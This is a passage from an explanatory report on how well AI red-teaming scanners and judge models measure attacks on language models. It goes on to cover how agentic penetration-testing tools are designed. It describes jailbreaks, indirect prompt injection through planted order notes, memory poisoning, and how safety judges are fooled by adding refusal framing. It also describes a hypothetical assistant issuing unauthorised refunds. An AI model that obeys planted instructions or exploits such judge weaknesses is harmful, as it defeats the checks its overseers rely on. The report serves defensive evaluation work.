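- The observed rate is below the false-positive rate. The corrected rate is then negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. If the scorer above reported 4%, the formula would give −1.2%.
- The observed rate is above the sensitivity, which pushes the corrected rate over 100%. In a small pilot, the AMT-X panel caught 19 of 20 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 5 of 14 harmless ones. With these error rates, the lenient result of 97.6% becomes 104%. The pilot's error rates evidently do not carry over to the main test, and Shen and colleagues describe the pilot as a sanity check only.
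- Sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1. The scorer is then close to guessing, and dividing by a number near zero makes the result unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains.
- The scorer makes different mistakes on the new replies than on the calibration set. A team that calibrates a judge on one model and then uses it on another is assuming that the errors stay the same.

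A measured attack success rate near zero reveals almost nothing about the true rate if the scorer misses most successful attacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in agents that handle transactions and, in one test, reported no failures at all.

Even a valid correction needs a lot of labelled data when successes are rare. If the team in the example estimated the specificity at 94% instead of 95%, its corrected rate would be 0.8%, and at 96% it would be 3.1%. To get the standard error of the specificity down to one percentage point, people would have to label about 475 failed attacks.

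### Four open scanners in 2024

Brokman and colleagues measured these errors by running garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against four models: Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They sorted about 35 types of attack into five categories, then labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand to check how often each tool's own scorer was right. The table gives the totals of their prompt counts and one of their success rates.

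| Scanner | Prompts | Categories of attack | Jailbreak success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 3,947 | Jailbreak, gradient-based, context and continuation, code generation | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,008 | Jailbreak, code generation | 48.6% |
| PyRIT | 330 | Jailbreak, multi-turn | 9% |
| Giskard | 190 | Jailbreak, context and continuation | 7.8% |

Gradient-based attacks are strings that software computes from a model's internal workings. Context-and-continuation attacks are prompts meant to draw out biased, toxic or implausible text, for instance by giving the model a passage to continue. Garak had by far the widest coverage, but more than 70% of its prompts were context-and-continuation attacks, and it had no multi-turn attacks at the time.

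Success rates need to be reported with the name of the tool, as the last column shows. All four scanners attacked the same model with what could be called jailbreaks, and their success rates ranged from 7.8% to 55%. Some of the difference could come from the scoring, because each scanner used its own scorer. Brokman and colleagues take garak's high rates as a sign of better attacks, which may be partly right.

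The scorers often misjudged whether an attack had succeeded. The largest margin of error was 26.4%, for garak's context-and-continuation tests on Command R. Brokman and colleagues equate this to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. CyberSecEval's code-generation tests had reported success rates of 10% to 19.5% and margins of 18% to 20%, so the margin was larger than the success rate in most cases.

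Brokman and colleagues conclude that the judge models in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable than the static rules in the other two tools. This is plausible, but some of the evidence looks wrong. Their table lists an error margin of 0.1% for PyRIT's multi-turn attacks on Command R and 22.7% for the same attacks on Llama 3. They labelled only 45 of these conversations across all four models, so a single wrong verdict would mean an error of more than 2%. The very small margins may be fractions printed as percentages, in which case PyRIT's advantage would shrink. The labelled set also left out ambiguous replies, which scorers probably judge less accurately.

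The individual mistakes are easier to interpret:

- A Giskard rule treated any reply with the word "unethical" as a refusal. The model had written that it was willing to produce unethical content.
- A garak rule looked for a certain name followed by a colon. The model used the name without the colon, so garak missed the success.
- A judge model read a reply with two parts, one a refusal and the other the forbidden advice. It recognised the advice as harmful but decided that any refusal made the whole reply safe.
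- Giskard's software invented a requirement that the assistant should offer users a way to report problems. The judge then marked a perfectly good refusal as a failure because it lacked one.

These figures describe software from the second half of 2024, and at least three of the four tools have changed since then. PyRIT has added packaged tests, garak has added adaptive probes, and Giskard's scanner now includes multi-turn jailbreaks. The comparison is still good evidence that buyers should ask how a scorer was tested, but it is too old to be the basis for choosing among these tools today.

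### The case for and against judge models

The main argument for judge models is that attacks can produce more replies than a team can read. One common attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 variations of a single request. The other argument is that nobody can list every phrase that makes a reply harmful, whereas a judge model can in principle assess what a reply means and avoid mistaking "I am willing to make unethical content" for a refusal. Brokman and colleagues also found it useful that some judges give explanations with their verdicts, which help developers trace mistakes.

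The case against judge models is that their verdicts vary so much. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a trained classifier with three judge models on the same replies. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies (its recall), and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). The judge models had similar or better precision, 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. For every 100 harmful replies, the classifier would flag about 117 replies, including false alarms, and the judge with the lowest recall would flag about 7.

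The judges were also easy to fool. When Gao left the harmful text unchanged and added harmless framing around it, each judge changed its verdict in 57% to 100% of cases. A single sentence of refusal at the start accounted for much of the effect. Models sometimes open with a refusal and then give harmful text even when no one is trying to fool the judge, as in the two-part reply that Brokman and colleagues found.

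*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from researchers in Munich and Montreal, concludes that automated judges are on average only slightly better than chance at scoring attacks. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers then compared these ratings with the verdicts of four well-known judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

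That conclusion needs a qualification. To save effort, people rated only replies that another scorer, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to score. Over all replies, the four scorers would almost certainly have been right more often. The study is stronger evidence about StrongREJECT itself: according to the published counts, only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper attaches the 22% to the harmless replies, but the counts and its description of the ratings both point the other way.)

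False positives especially inflate the measured success rate of attacks like Best-of-N, which make many attempts at each goal and count as successful if any reply is flagged as harmful. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and the attack makes 100 attempts at each goal. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag per goal is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so the tool would report a success rate of about 63% even if the model never produced anything harmful.

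*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal and multiplying the success rate by the scorer's precision. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, this lowers the rate from 6.7% to 1.8%. This method is simpler than the full correction and removes the false flags, but it does not add back the successes the scorer missed.

### Does a panel of judges help?

A panel of judges should be much more accurate than a single judge if their mistakes are independent. For example, if three judges each catch 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flag 5% of failed ones, requiring at least two to agree raises the catch rate to 97% and lowers the false-flag rate to 0.7%. But language models learn from similar data and may misjudge the same replies, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

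The rule for combining judges' votes also changes the success rate. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, asked models trick questions about a passage of text and counted an attack as successful if the answer contradicted the passage or went beyond it. Eight judges scored the answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The strictest judge gave a success rate of 0.20% and the most lenient gave 15.88%. Depending on which judges were on the panel, a majority vote gave 4.18% or 5.52%, and a unanimous vote gave 1.08% or 1.93%.

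Alotaibi and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, so they measured agreement with another model rather than with people. By that measure, unanimous voting caught only 17% of the bad answers, and about half of its flags were correct. They report an accuracy above 93% for majority voting, but if 5% of answers are bad, a judge that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) looked at disagreement between judges in attacks on newer models. An attacker model held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models then scored every reply from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (complete and usable content), and the attacker never saw the scores. An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5.

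Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, and all three judges agreed on each of them. Most of the judges' disagreements were about whether a refusal was hard or soft, which doesn't affect the success rate. Owiredu-Ashley reports that in several other rounds a single judge would have produced a false positive or a false negative. But nobody labelled the replies by hand, so it is impossible to know whether the majority was right. Each model also graded its own replies, and the sample was too small to tell whether this biased the scores.

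In three of the study's rounds against Gemini, the attacker model refused to write an attack. Gemini therefore faced fewer attacks than the other two, which may have made it look safer than it was.

In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) tested a panel of GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which decides by majority vote, against human labels on 1,100 replies from three public datasets. Their coding agent repeatedly rewrites an attack program and keeps the changes that raise the program's score, so a bad scorer would lead the agent to keep the wrong changes.

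With StrongREJECT's written criteria, the panel's precision averaged only 66.5%, because it flagged replies that discussed a harmful topic without giving real help. Gautam and colleagues wrote new criteria based on whether the reply provides usable instructions or otherwise makes harm easier. Precision rose to 91.3%, while recall fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. The judges and the voting rule stayed the same, so the gain in precision came from the new criteria.

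The new criteria produced different errors on different datasets. The panel's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 15% more replies than were actually harmful on JailbreakBench and about 16% fewer on WildGuardMix. A correction based on either dataset would make the results on the other worse, so a team needs labels from its own system and attacks.

The most practical approach for a small team may be to have a judge model flag likely successes and then read every flagged reply. In the example of 1,000 attacks, the team would read 67 replies and confirm 18 successes. Finding the two missed successes among the other 933 replies is much harder, since a random sample of 100 would miss both about four times in five. The team should therefore report the confirmed 1.8% as a minimum success rate.

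## What coverage means for tools that attack AI systems

An attack success rate describes only the attacks that a tool ran. If the shop's probe library never puts anything in an order note, its report can look spotless even though a stranger could redirect the assistant through one. Vendors answer this worry by advertising coverage, but they use the word for four different things:

- Probe count is the number of packaged tests in the tool.
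- Named weaknesses are the kinds of failure the tool claims to test for, such as leaked data or biased answers.
- Reach is the set of parts that the tests get to: the model, the application around it, the documents it retrieves, its stored memory, the software it can call and any other agents it works with.
- Detection rate is the share of the system's real weaknesses that the tool finds.

A buyer wants the detection rate, which is the number of weaknesses found divided by the number present. A tool reports how many it found, but nobody knows how many are present in a real system, so the rate can't be calculated. John-Mathews and Combessie (2026), in *Best AI agent red teaming tools in 2026*, point out that testers of ordinary software can run a scanner against a database of known vulnerabilities and measure how many it detects. They argue that this doesn't work for AI applications, because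 their failures depend too much on each application's data, users and purpose. Both work for Giskard and rank its product first, but their argument counts against every vendor's figures, including Giskard's.

A team can get a partial answer by planting weaknesses. The shop's developers could build a copy of the assistant with ten deliberate flaws, such as a refund function with no upper limit. If a tool finds seven, its detection rate on that copy is 70%. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, and the result applies only to the kinds of flaw the developers thought to plant. They also need a rule for counting weaknesses. If 100 wordings all make the assistant reveal an address and one fix would stop them all, it is probably best to count them as one weakness.

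Probe counts are much easier to get, but they depend on what is being counted. Cankurt counts more than 50 probe modules in garak, John-Mathews and Combessie count more than 120 vulnerability categories, and the project page of Augustus, a rival scanner, reports more than 160 probe types for garak. NVIDIA's own project page for garak 0.15.0 lists 21 families, one of which sends an empty prompt. All four counts could be right, since a family can contain many probes.

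Augustus's page compares its own count of 210 with garak's 160 and Promptfoo's "119 plugins + 36 strategies". A Promptfoo plugin generates the test and a strategy determines how to deliver it, so a reader could add the two numbers to get 155 or multiply them to get up to 4,284 combinations, but neither figure is comparable with 210. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* says two strategies give most users "comprehensive coverage", but that can only refer to delivery, because the plugins determine which weaknesses the tool looks for.

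### One jailbreak, a hundred times

Suppose the shop's team draws a grid with the ways an attack can reach the assistant across the top and the possible harms down the side. Library A contains 100 rewordings of a single-message jailbreak, all meant to produce forbidden text, and Library B contains 12 varied probes.

| | Single message | Several messages | Order note | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
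| **Forbidden text** | A: 100, B: 2 | | | |
| **Another customer's data** | B: 2 | B: 2 | B: 2 | |
| **Unauthorised refund** | | B: 2 | B: 2 | |

Library A has eight times as many probes as library B but covers only one of the 12 cells, while B covers six. Only B could reveal that an order note can redirect the assistant. Neither library tests stored memory.

However, B made only two attempts in each cell, which would probably miss a weakness that an attack exploits only 5% of the time. A tick shows only that the tool tried something in that cell, so the number of attempts is more useful.

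The grid also depends on who draws it. If the team split the single-message column by type of encoding, library A could fill dozens of cells with the same jailbreak encoded in different ways. And the grid has no cells for failures that nobody has imagined.

Research on general benchmarks, rather than red-teaming tools, shows how uneven coverage can be. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) used software that splits a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of concepts, then checked which of them ten common benchmarks test. A few concepts dominated, including English Premier League football. Concepts about how an assistant should handle role-play were among the least covered, and 314 concepts were missing altogether. The method also found some model weaknesses that other researchers had already documented,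 which is a useful check on its results, but it cannot detect gaps outside its own list of concepts.

OWASP AI Exchange's *5. AI security testing*, part of a community guide to AI security, recommends that testers first list the target's agents, tools, data sources and every point where outside input enters. They should then try prompt injection at each of those points, with separate single-turn and multi-turn tests. The columns of the grid then come from the organization's own system instead of a vendor's feature list. The guide also recommends first checking that the controls work under normal conditions, because otherwise testers can't distinguish a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

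### What five tools document

The grid below shows what five tools offered in late 2026, mostly according to their own documentation. "Built in" means the tool comes with a ready-made test or attack. A dash means the feature was not checked, so the tool may still offer it.

| Tool | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Indirect injection | Tool misuse | Memory | Images or audio | Languages other than English |
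|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Built in | Built in, off by default | Built in | Built in, off by default | – | – | – |
| PyRIT | Built in | Built in | Built in | Possible with custom code | Possible with custom code | Built in | Built in |
| Promptfoo | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | – |
| Giskard Hub | Built in | Built in | – | Built in | – | Not found | – |
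| DeepTeam | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Not found | Not found | Built in |

Microsoft's user guide for PyRIT lists converters for text, audio, images and video, but the table's entries for PyRIT on tool misuse, memory and languages follow the Cloud Security Alliance's evaluation. Promptfoo's image and audio entry comes from *Red Team Frameworks and Plugins*, a third-party post. The Giskard row describes the company's commercial platform. Rivera Campos (2025) described Giskard's open-source scanner as basic heuristic testing when she announced the company's multi-turn scanner in *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming*. The DeepTeam row follows *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, the project page for version 1.0.9 by Confident AI, which makes the tool.

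The same "built in" label can cover very different tests, so counting those cells would be a poor way to choose a tool. To test indirect injection, garak builds a prompt that contains a document and the planted instruction. One Promptfoo plug-in puts the attack in a variable, such as the customer's name, that the application inserts into its prompt. Another Promptfoo feature generates poisoned documents for the tester to add to the application's knowledge base, and PyRIT can put the attack in a storage account.

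For the shop, a prompt that contains a fake order note tests whether the model obeys instructions in notes. Only a real note in a real order tests whether the order service passes the text on, whether a filter removes it, and whether the assistant reads it.

The term "multi-turn" is used just as loosely. garak's agent probe, Agent Breaker, is officially a multi-turn attack, but every turn starts a new conversation. The attacker model uses its earlier failures to adjust its next attempt, but the target receives only a series of unrelated opening messages. Giskard's *Prompt Injection (OWASP LLM 01)* describes a probe whose multi-turn variant puts an entire invented conversation into one message. Neither probe would show whether the shop's assistant can be manipulated over ten rounds of friendly conversation.

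For tool misuse, the main difference is what information the scorer receives. Agent Breaker asks the target for a list of its tools if the user has not supplied one, looks for weaknesses in each tool, and makes up to five attempts per tool. A judge model then reads the agent's responses, so it may miss a refund that the shop's assistant issues without mentioning it. John-Mathews and Combessie similarly argue that an agent's reply may be just "DONE", while the important evidence is which function it called and with what arguments.

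DeepTeam's connector has the same limitation by default, because Confident AI specifies that it takes one string and returns one string. The user would have to write code that adds the record of tool calls to the reply.

Coverage also depends on default settings. Garak nominally runs every probe by default, but its reference documentation marks both Agent Breaker and the multi-turn probe GOAT as inactive, so a team that runs garak unchanged would get neither test. The list of probes on NVIDIA's project page also omits both. If turned on, GOAT attempts five randomly chosen goals with up to five turns each, or at most 25 attack messages with one conversation per goal. This is enough to count as "built in", though the test is small.

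Feature tables also go out of date quickly. On 4 June 2026, John-Mathews and Combessie listed garak as not supporting tool calling, although Cankurt's review of 19 May had already recorded the release of Agent Breaker.

### An evaluation of PyRIT for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, looked at one tool in much more detail. Working with OWASP AI Exchange, its evaluators connected PyRIT to GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI services and compared its features with an earlier guide to red-teaming agents, which has 12 categories of threat. Their report, published on 15 June 2026, rates seven capabilities specific to agents:

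| Capability | Rating |
|---|---|
| Role escalation | Supported, with custom prompts and scorers |
| Memory poisoning | Supported, but limited to analysing replies |
| Goal manipulation | Supported, through Crescendo |
| Tool misuse | Partial, because PyRIT cannot observe tool calls |
| Behaviour over long tasks | Partial, with no built-in detection of drift |
| The agent's internal state | Not supported |
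| Coordination between agents | Not supported |

Most of these gaps exist because PyRIT only sends messages and reads replies. It can send an agent a request to switch off a firewall and record the reply, but it cannot check whether the firewall is still on. The evaluators recommend connecting PyRIT to a simulated environment or to the agent's own logs, which the user would have to set up.

The report also gives percentages, including 80% for testing agents through prompts and 40% for validating the whole system. It gives no formula for them, so they are best treated as the evaluators' opinions. The ratings in the table are more useful because a reader can check each one.

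An appendix shows how a tool can be listed as covering a weakness without testing for it. It contains 20 prompts for memory poisoning and 20 for tool misuse. Each is sent as a single message, and a judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal. The memory prompts falsely state that the agent received some permission in the past, so they test only whether the model believes this. A test of stored memory would have to plant something in one exchange and check whether it affects a later one. Promptfoo's memory-poisoning plug-in comes closer, since its example configuration gives each test a session in which the agent can remember earlier messages.

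The appendix lists one success in 20 attempts for memory poisoning and none in 20 for tool misuse. These may be sample figures rather than results, since the "next steps" that follow begin with carrying out the test plan. Even if they are real results, they are weak evidence. Under the plan, attacks on a well-guarded model should succeed less than 5% of the time, but zero successes in 20 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. The evaluators would need 59 attempts without a success to put the upper 95% confidence limit below 5%.

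The evaluation also predates PyRIT's version 1.0, which removed the earlier programming interfaces, according to Rubinlake. The evaluators complained that PyRIT had no official library of attack patterns, but Microsoft's user guide now includes ready-made datasets and standard scenarios. The ratings for agents may also have changed, so a buyer should check them against the current version.

### What OWASP and MITRE labels show

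Many tools label their tests with entries from public lists. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems. DeepTeam can start from such a list. When the user chooses the OWASP top ten, for example, the software selects matching weaknesses and attacks.

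The labels are useful for finding gaps. If a tool has no test under "excessive agency", OWASP's term for an AI system that can do more than it should, the shop probably needs something else to check refunds. A label is much weaker evidence that a tool tests a risk well, because it doesn't show how many attempts the tool makes, which part of the system they reach, or how reliable the scorer is. A tool with one single-message probe for each OWASP entry could claim to cover all ten, while Library B, with its order notes and refunds, might cover only three: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency.

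Some entries can barely be tested by sending messages. The 2025 list includes supply-chain risks, such as a model file that someone tampered with before the shop downloaded it. A conversation with the assistant might expose the tampering, but checking where the file came from would be a better test.

Even the category numbers are unreliable, because OWASP reorganised its list for 2025. Agent Breaker is tagged LLM01, LLM07 and LLM08, but its documentation links to LLM06 in the 2025 edition, which is excessive agency. The tags make sense in the previous edition, where LLM07 was insecure plug-in design and LLM08 was excessive agency. In the 2025 edition, LLM07 is system prompt leakage and LLM08 is weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many retrieval systems use to find documents. A dashboard that applied the new names to the old numbers would wrongly show that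 garak had tested the retrieval system.

The same problem affects garak's probes for conversation leaks through web links, which are tagged LLM02 and LLM06. LLM06 used to mean disclosure of sensitive information, which fits these probes, but it now means excessive agency. Giskard uses the new meaning in *Excessive Agency (OWASP LLM 06)*, its tests of unauthorised access to functions and records. Software that merged the two tools' results by number would put leaked conversations and misused functions under one heading.

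Vendors sometimes infer more from the lists than the lists support. John-Mathews and Combessie note that goal hijacking and tool misuse are the top two risks on OWASP's 2026 list for agents, and claim that single-turn scanners cannot detect either. But a single planted order note could make the shop's assistant issue a refund, and a single-turn scanner could find this if it had access to the order notes and the payment log. In this case, the scanner's access matters more than the number of turns.

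### Does running several tools solve the problem?

Running several tools has become easier. The Cloud Security Alliance describes BlackIce, a package that Databricks released in January 2026 with 14 AI security tools, including PyRIT, in one container. Users do not have to install 14 programs with conflicting requirements, but the package alone does not show how much each tool adds.

The tools share many methods. PyRIT, Promptfoo and DeepTeam all offer Crescendo, while garak, Promptfoo and Giskard all offer GOAT. PyRIT can use HarmBench's prompts, and so can Promptfoo, through a plug-in. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that Dreadnode's library of transformations includes some of PyRIT's. Adding up the tools' probe counts would therefore count some attacks several times. Bohacek and colleagues found that general benchmarks within a single suite also overlapped substantially.

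Tools that use the same methods may still produce different findings. Two versions of Crescendo, for example, may use different attacker models, goals and scorers. The four scanners that Brokman and colleagues compared had very different jailbreak rates on the same model, but those rates do not show whether the scanners found the same weaknesses. To measure the overlap, a team would have to run the tools on one target, confirm the findings and check which ones match.

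With matched findings, the team could also estimate how many weaknesses both tools missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one tool finds 12 weaknesses in the shop's assistant, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Together they have found 16. The estimated total is:

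12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two tools would then have a combined detection rate of 80%. But the formula assumes that finding a weakness with one tool makes it no more likely that the other will find it. Tools that share attacks violate this assumption, so their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. In the extreme case, two tools that send only chat messages might find the same ten weaknesses. The formula would give a total of ten and a detection rate of 100%, although neither tool had tested any order notes.

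Each added tool also produces false positives that somebody has to read. For the shop, a second tool is worth this trouble mainly if it fills cells that the first leaves empty. A team that already uses PyRIT might add Promptfoo for its ready-made memory tests, but would gain less from another set of single-message jailbreaks. If no tool puts text in real order notes, the team can write a few notes and check the payment log by hand.

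## How agentic penetration-testing tools work

A tool that attacks a chatbot mostly sends messages and reads the replies. An agentic penetration-testing tool may start with nothing but a web address and, according to Peng and colleagues, run dozens or even hundreds of operations before it finishes. It can't plan all of them in advance, because each one depends on what the earlier ones turned up. Most of these tools therefore repeat a loop:

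1. The agent observes the current state, such as the text of a web page or the output of a scan.
2. It plans by choosing the next action.
3. It acts, usually by running a command or another program against the target.
4. It records the result for later steps.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle but treats memory as a separate component. Recording deserves its own step because so many runs fail there. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 200 failed runs by five systems. In 18% of them, the agent forgot something it had already found, such as a password. In 26% it lacked a tool or got a command's syntax wrong, and in 16% it committed too early to one line of attack.

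Peng and colleagues compare the tools by five design choices, each of which addresses a weakness of the basic loop:

| Choice | Problem it addresses | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent or several | One model has to keep the whole test in its working context | Details get lost when agents hand over work |
| Linear, tree or graph plan | The agent needs something else to try after a failure | The plan itself takes effort to keep up to date |
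| Compressed or stored memory | The output outgrows what the model can read reliably | A summary may omit the one detail that matters |
| Method of running tools | The model writes faulty commands | Ready-made actions are less flexible |
| Retrieval of outside knowledge | The model's training data are older than the newest flaws | The wrong document sends the agent in the wrong direction |

### One agent or several

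A typical team of agents has a planner, an executor that runs commands, and a summariser that condenses the output so the planner can follow the whole test without reading thousands of lines of scan results. In some tools, such as ARACNE, the agents always work in the same order. In others, such as PTFusion, a lead agent decides whether the next job goes to a reconnaissance agent or an attack agent. A fixed order is more predictable, but an early mistake carries through to later steps. A lead agent can change course, but if it misunderstands the situation, it may misdirect the whole team.

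A single agent avoids the handovers, and Peng and colleagues see a gradual return to this design as backbone models improve. Deng and colleagues argue that many of the elaborate designs were workarounds for the weaknesses of 2023 models. On the same 104 web tasks, their five systems completed between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. They say the gap between the best and worst systems narrowed greatly, because they divide it by the lowest score. In percentage points, it shrank only from 12 to 9, so the design still made some difference with the newer model.

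The number of agents also depends on the definition. Peng and colleagues count a model as an agent if it has its own role and context and the authority to make decisions. They note that Deng and colleagues (2026) call their system, PentestGPT v2, a single agent although it includes a summariser. But He and colleagues list the same system as multi-agent.

### Lines, trees and graphs

The simplest plan is to explore the target, find weaknesses, and then exploit them, in that order. PentestAgent works through three such phases and passes its findings from each to the next. This suits easy targets, but in real tests, testers often have to return to an earlier phase. For example, a tester who gets into an employee's account needs to explore again, since the account may give access to pages the tester couldn't see before. Some tools therefore add rules that let the agent go back.

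A tree keeps track of several possible attacks at once. The original PentestGPT introduced this design, with the target at the root and a branch for each approach. Each task has a status, so when one branch fails, the tester can go back and try another. But an agent can't easily use information from one branch in another. A password from the website branch might open the mail server, but an agent working with only the mail server branch's notes would not know about it.

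A graph can record such connections. VulnBot uses one to track which tasks depend on others. CHECKMATE lists the conditions each action requires and the effects it should have, and a conventional planning program then works out which actions are possible. This prevents some illogical plans, but the program still relies on correct facts. If the language model wrongly records that a login worked, every later step that needs the login will be based on that mistake.

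Some tools combine these structures. VulnBot runs three phases in sequence but uses a graph within each phase, so "graph-based" describes only part of its design.

None of these structures by itself lets an agent judge how long to persist with an attack. A human tester can often guess whether an approach will take three more steps or thirty. PentestGPT v2 tries to estimate this from how many steps seem to remain, how strong the evidence is, how full the model's context is and the past success rate. It searches broadly at first, then concentrates on promising branches and drops those that look too hard. Deng and colleagues report that adding difficulty estimates reduced the rate of planning and memory failures from 58% to 27%. This supports their explanation of the failures, although they were testing their own idea.

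### Memory

Long tests produce a lot of text, and the model may reread all of it at every step, as in a multi-turn attack on a chatbot. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model would reread 9.9 million tokens of old output over 100 steps. If the scaffold never kept more than 20,000 tokens, the total would be about 1.9 million, plus the tokens used to write summaries. Keeping everything can also make the agent less accurate, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text.

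The crudest solution is to truncate long output. When a command's output exceeds 30,000 characters, AutoPentest keeps only the first 3,000 and the last 3,000. This takes little computation, but it would drop a password in the middle of a long file. PentestGPT v2 instead starts to summarise less relevant material when the context is 40% full, and deletes older material above 70%. Summarising can also hurt performance. Peng and colleagues cite tests of another system, EnIGMA, in which an overly simple summariser lowered the success rate by 2.6%.

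The tool can keep what it saves in a running summary in the prompt, in a separate file or database, or in notes attached to the plan. Tinyctfer, for example, requires the agent to make a note as soon as it finds a login or a vulnerability. VulnBot keeps a database of tasks that worked and retrieves similar ones to help it plan.

PentAGI also keeps successful approaches for future use, according to its project page. This could help a company that tests the same systems every month. A consultancy would need to keep each client's records separate, because otherwise details of one client's network could turn up in another's test.

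### Running tools and looking things up

The scaffold turns the model's choices into actions. Nearly every tool lets the model run system commands or Python code. Most add established security programs, such as Nmap, and some add software that needs a continuous session, such as a web browser. Code is the most flexible option, but the model must write it correctly. Ready-made actions are more reliable because the model fills in a few details instead of writing the whole command.

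Developers often call these ready-made actions "skills", but the word has more than one meaning. In PentestGPT v2, a skill performs an attack by combining several programs, and it includes alternatives in case the first choice fails. Strix's documentation uses the word for packages of expert knowledge that the agent reads about particular vulnerabilities and techniques.

The scaffold can also limit which programs each agent can use. An agent with access to every program is simpler to build but easier to misuse. PTFusion puts reconnaissance and attack programs on separate MCP servers, which keeps the reconnaissance agent from launching an attack by mistake.

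Many tools run their commands inside a container, a closed-off environment on the tester's computer. PentAGI's project page advertises "complete isolation". The container protects the tester's computer from faulty code, but it can't isolate the agent from the target, because the agent must connect to the target to test it. If the container has unrestricted network access, it also doesn't keep the agent away from other people's systems.

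Some tools draw on attack manuals, solutions to practice challenges and catalogues such as CVE, which are supposed to help with vulnerabilities that emerged after the model's training. Finding the right entry is difficult. A search by meaning may treat two versions of the same program as nearly identical, even when only one has the flaw. A search for the exact version avoids this error but may find nothing if the catalogue uses a different name for the program. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, three of the six tools with knowledge bases scored significantly better without them.

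### Five products under one label

Lists of "AI pentesting tools" mix at least five kinds of product, which differ in what the buyer gets and in who or what does the work.

| Product | Example | What chooses the next step | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to a human | The original PentestGPT | A person, with the model's advice | The person |
| Autonomous agent | Strix, PentAGI, CAI | The tool's own agents | The tool |
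| Connector to security software | HexStrike AI | A model that the user connects | Programs behind the connector |
| Instructions for a coding agent | A penetration-testing prompt for Claude Code | The coding agent | The coding agent |
| Managed commercial service | XBOW, Horizon3's NodeZero | The vendor's system | The vendor's system |

Deng and colleagues write on the project's publication page that the original PentestGPT had three modules: one for reasoning, one for generating commands and one for parsing the results. This version is still available as "pentestgpt-legacy", but the software they offered under the main name in August 2026 runs without a human in the loop. It directs Claude Code or Codex, two general coding agents, through a series of stages.

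PentestGPT's website numbers its autonomous release 1.0, while the system in the February 2026 research paper is called v2. A review that mentions only "PentestGPT" could therefore be about an adviser, a set of stages for somebody else's coding agent, or a research system with difficulty estimates.

Strix and PentAGI fit the second category, according to their own documentation. Strix's project page describes teams of agents with a browser, command lines, a Python environment and software for intercepting web traffic. Strix's *How it works* adds that the agents share files and a record of that traffic but keep separate conversations. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an orchestrator that coordinates a researcher, a developer that plans the attack and an executor that runs it.

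CAI is harder to classify. He and colleagues list it as an open-source system with several agents, but such a system can still require a person to approve every step. CAI probably belongs with Strix and PentAGI, though a buyer should check how much supervision a particular setup requires.

HexStrike AI is mainly a connector, which its project page describes as an MCP server that lets models such as Claude and GPT run more than 150 security programs. Two users running the same copy with different models could get quite different results. The page also advertises more than 12 autonomous agents, so HexStrike AI could also belong to the second category. Peng and colleagues treat it as a component for other systems.

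The fourth kind of product can be as small as a text file that explains the task and the rules, because the coding agent that reads it already has a loop, some memory and the ability to run commands. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code and Kimi CLI with simple prompts outscored most of the specialised tools.

With a managed service, the customer buys tests or continuous monitoring and the vendor maintains the system. *Horizon3 hits $2bn for AI that hacks your own network* (Dina, 2026) describes Horizon3's product as AI that continuously attacks a customer's network to find holes. The company had just raised $250 million, which shows that investors expect demand but is little evidence of how the product works. A vendor can call a product AI whether or not a language model plans the attacks, so a buyer who wants an agentic tool in the strict sense would need to ask whether one does.

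XBOW is the name of both a company that sells automated testing and the company's set of 104 practice web challenges. When a researcher reports a result "on XBOW", the score is normally for a tool other than the company's own.

The same name can also refer to products in two categories. For example, Strix is both an open-source agent and a hosted platform that monitors a customer's systems and proposes fixes.

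### How tools check their findings

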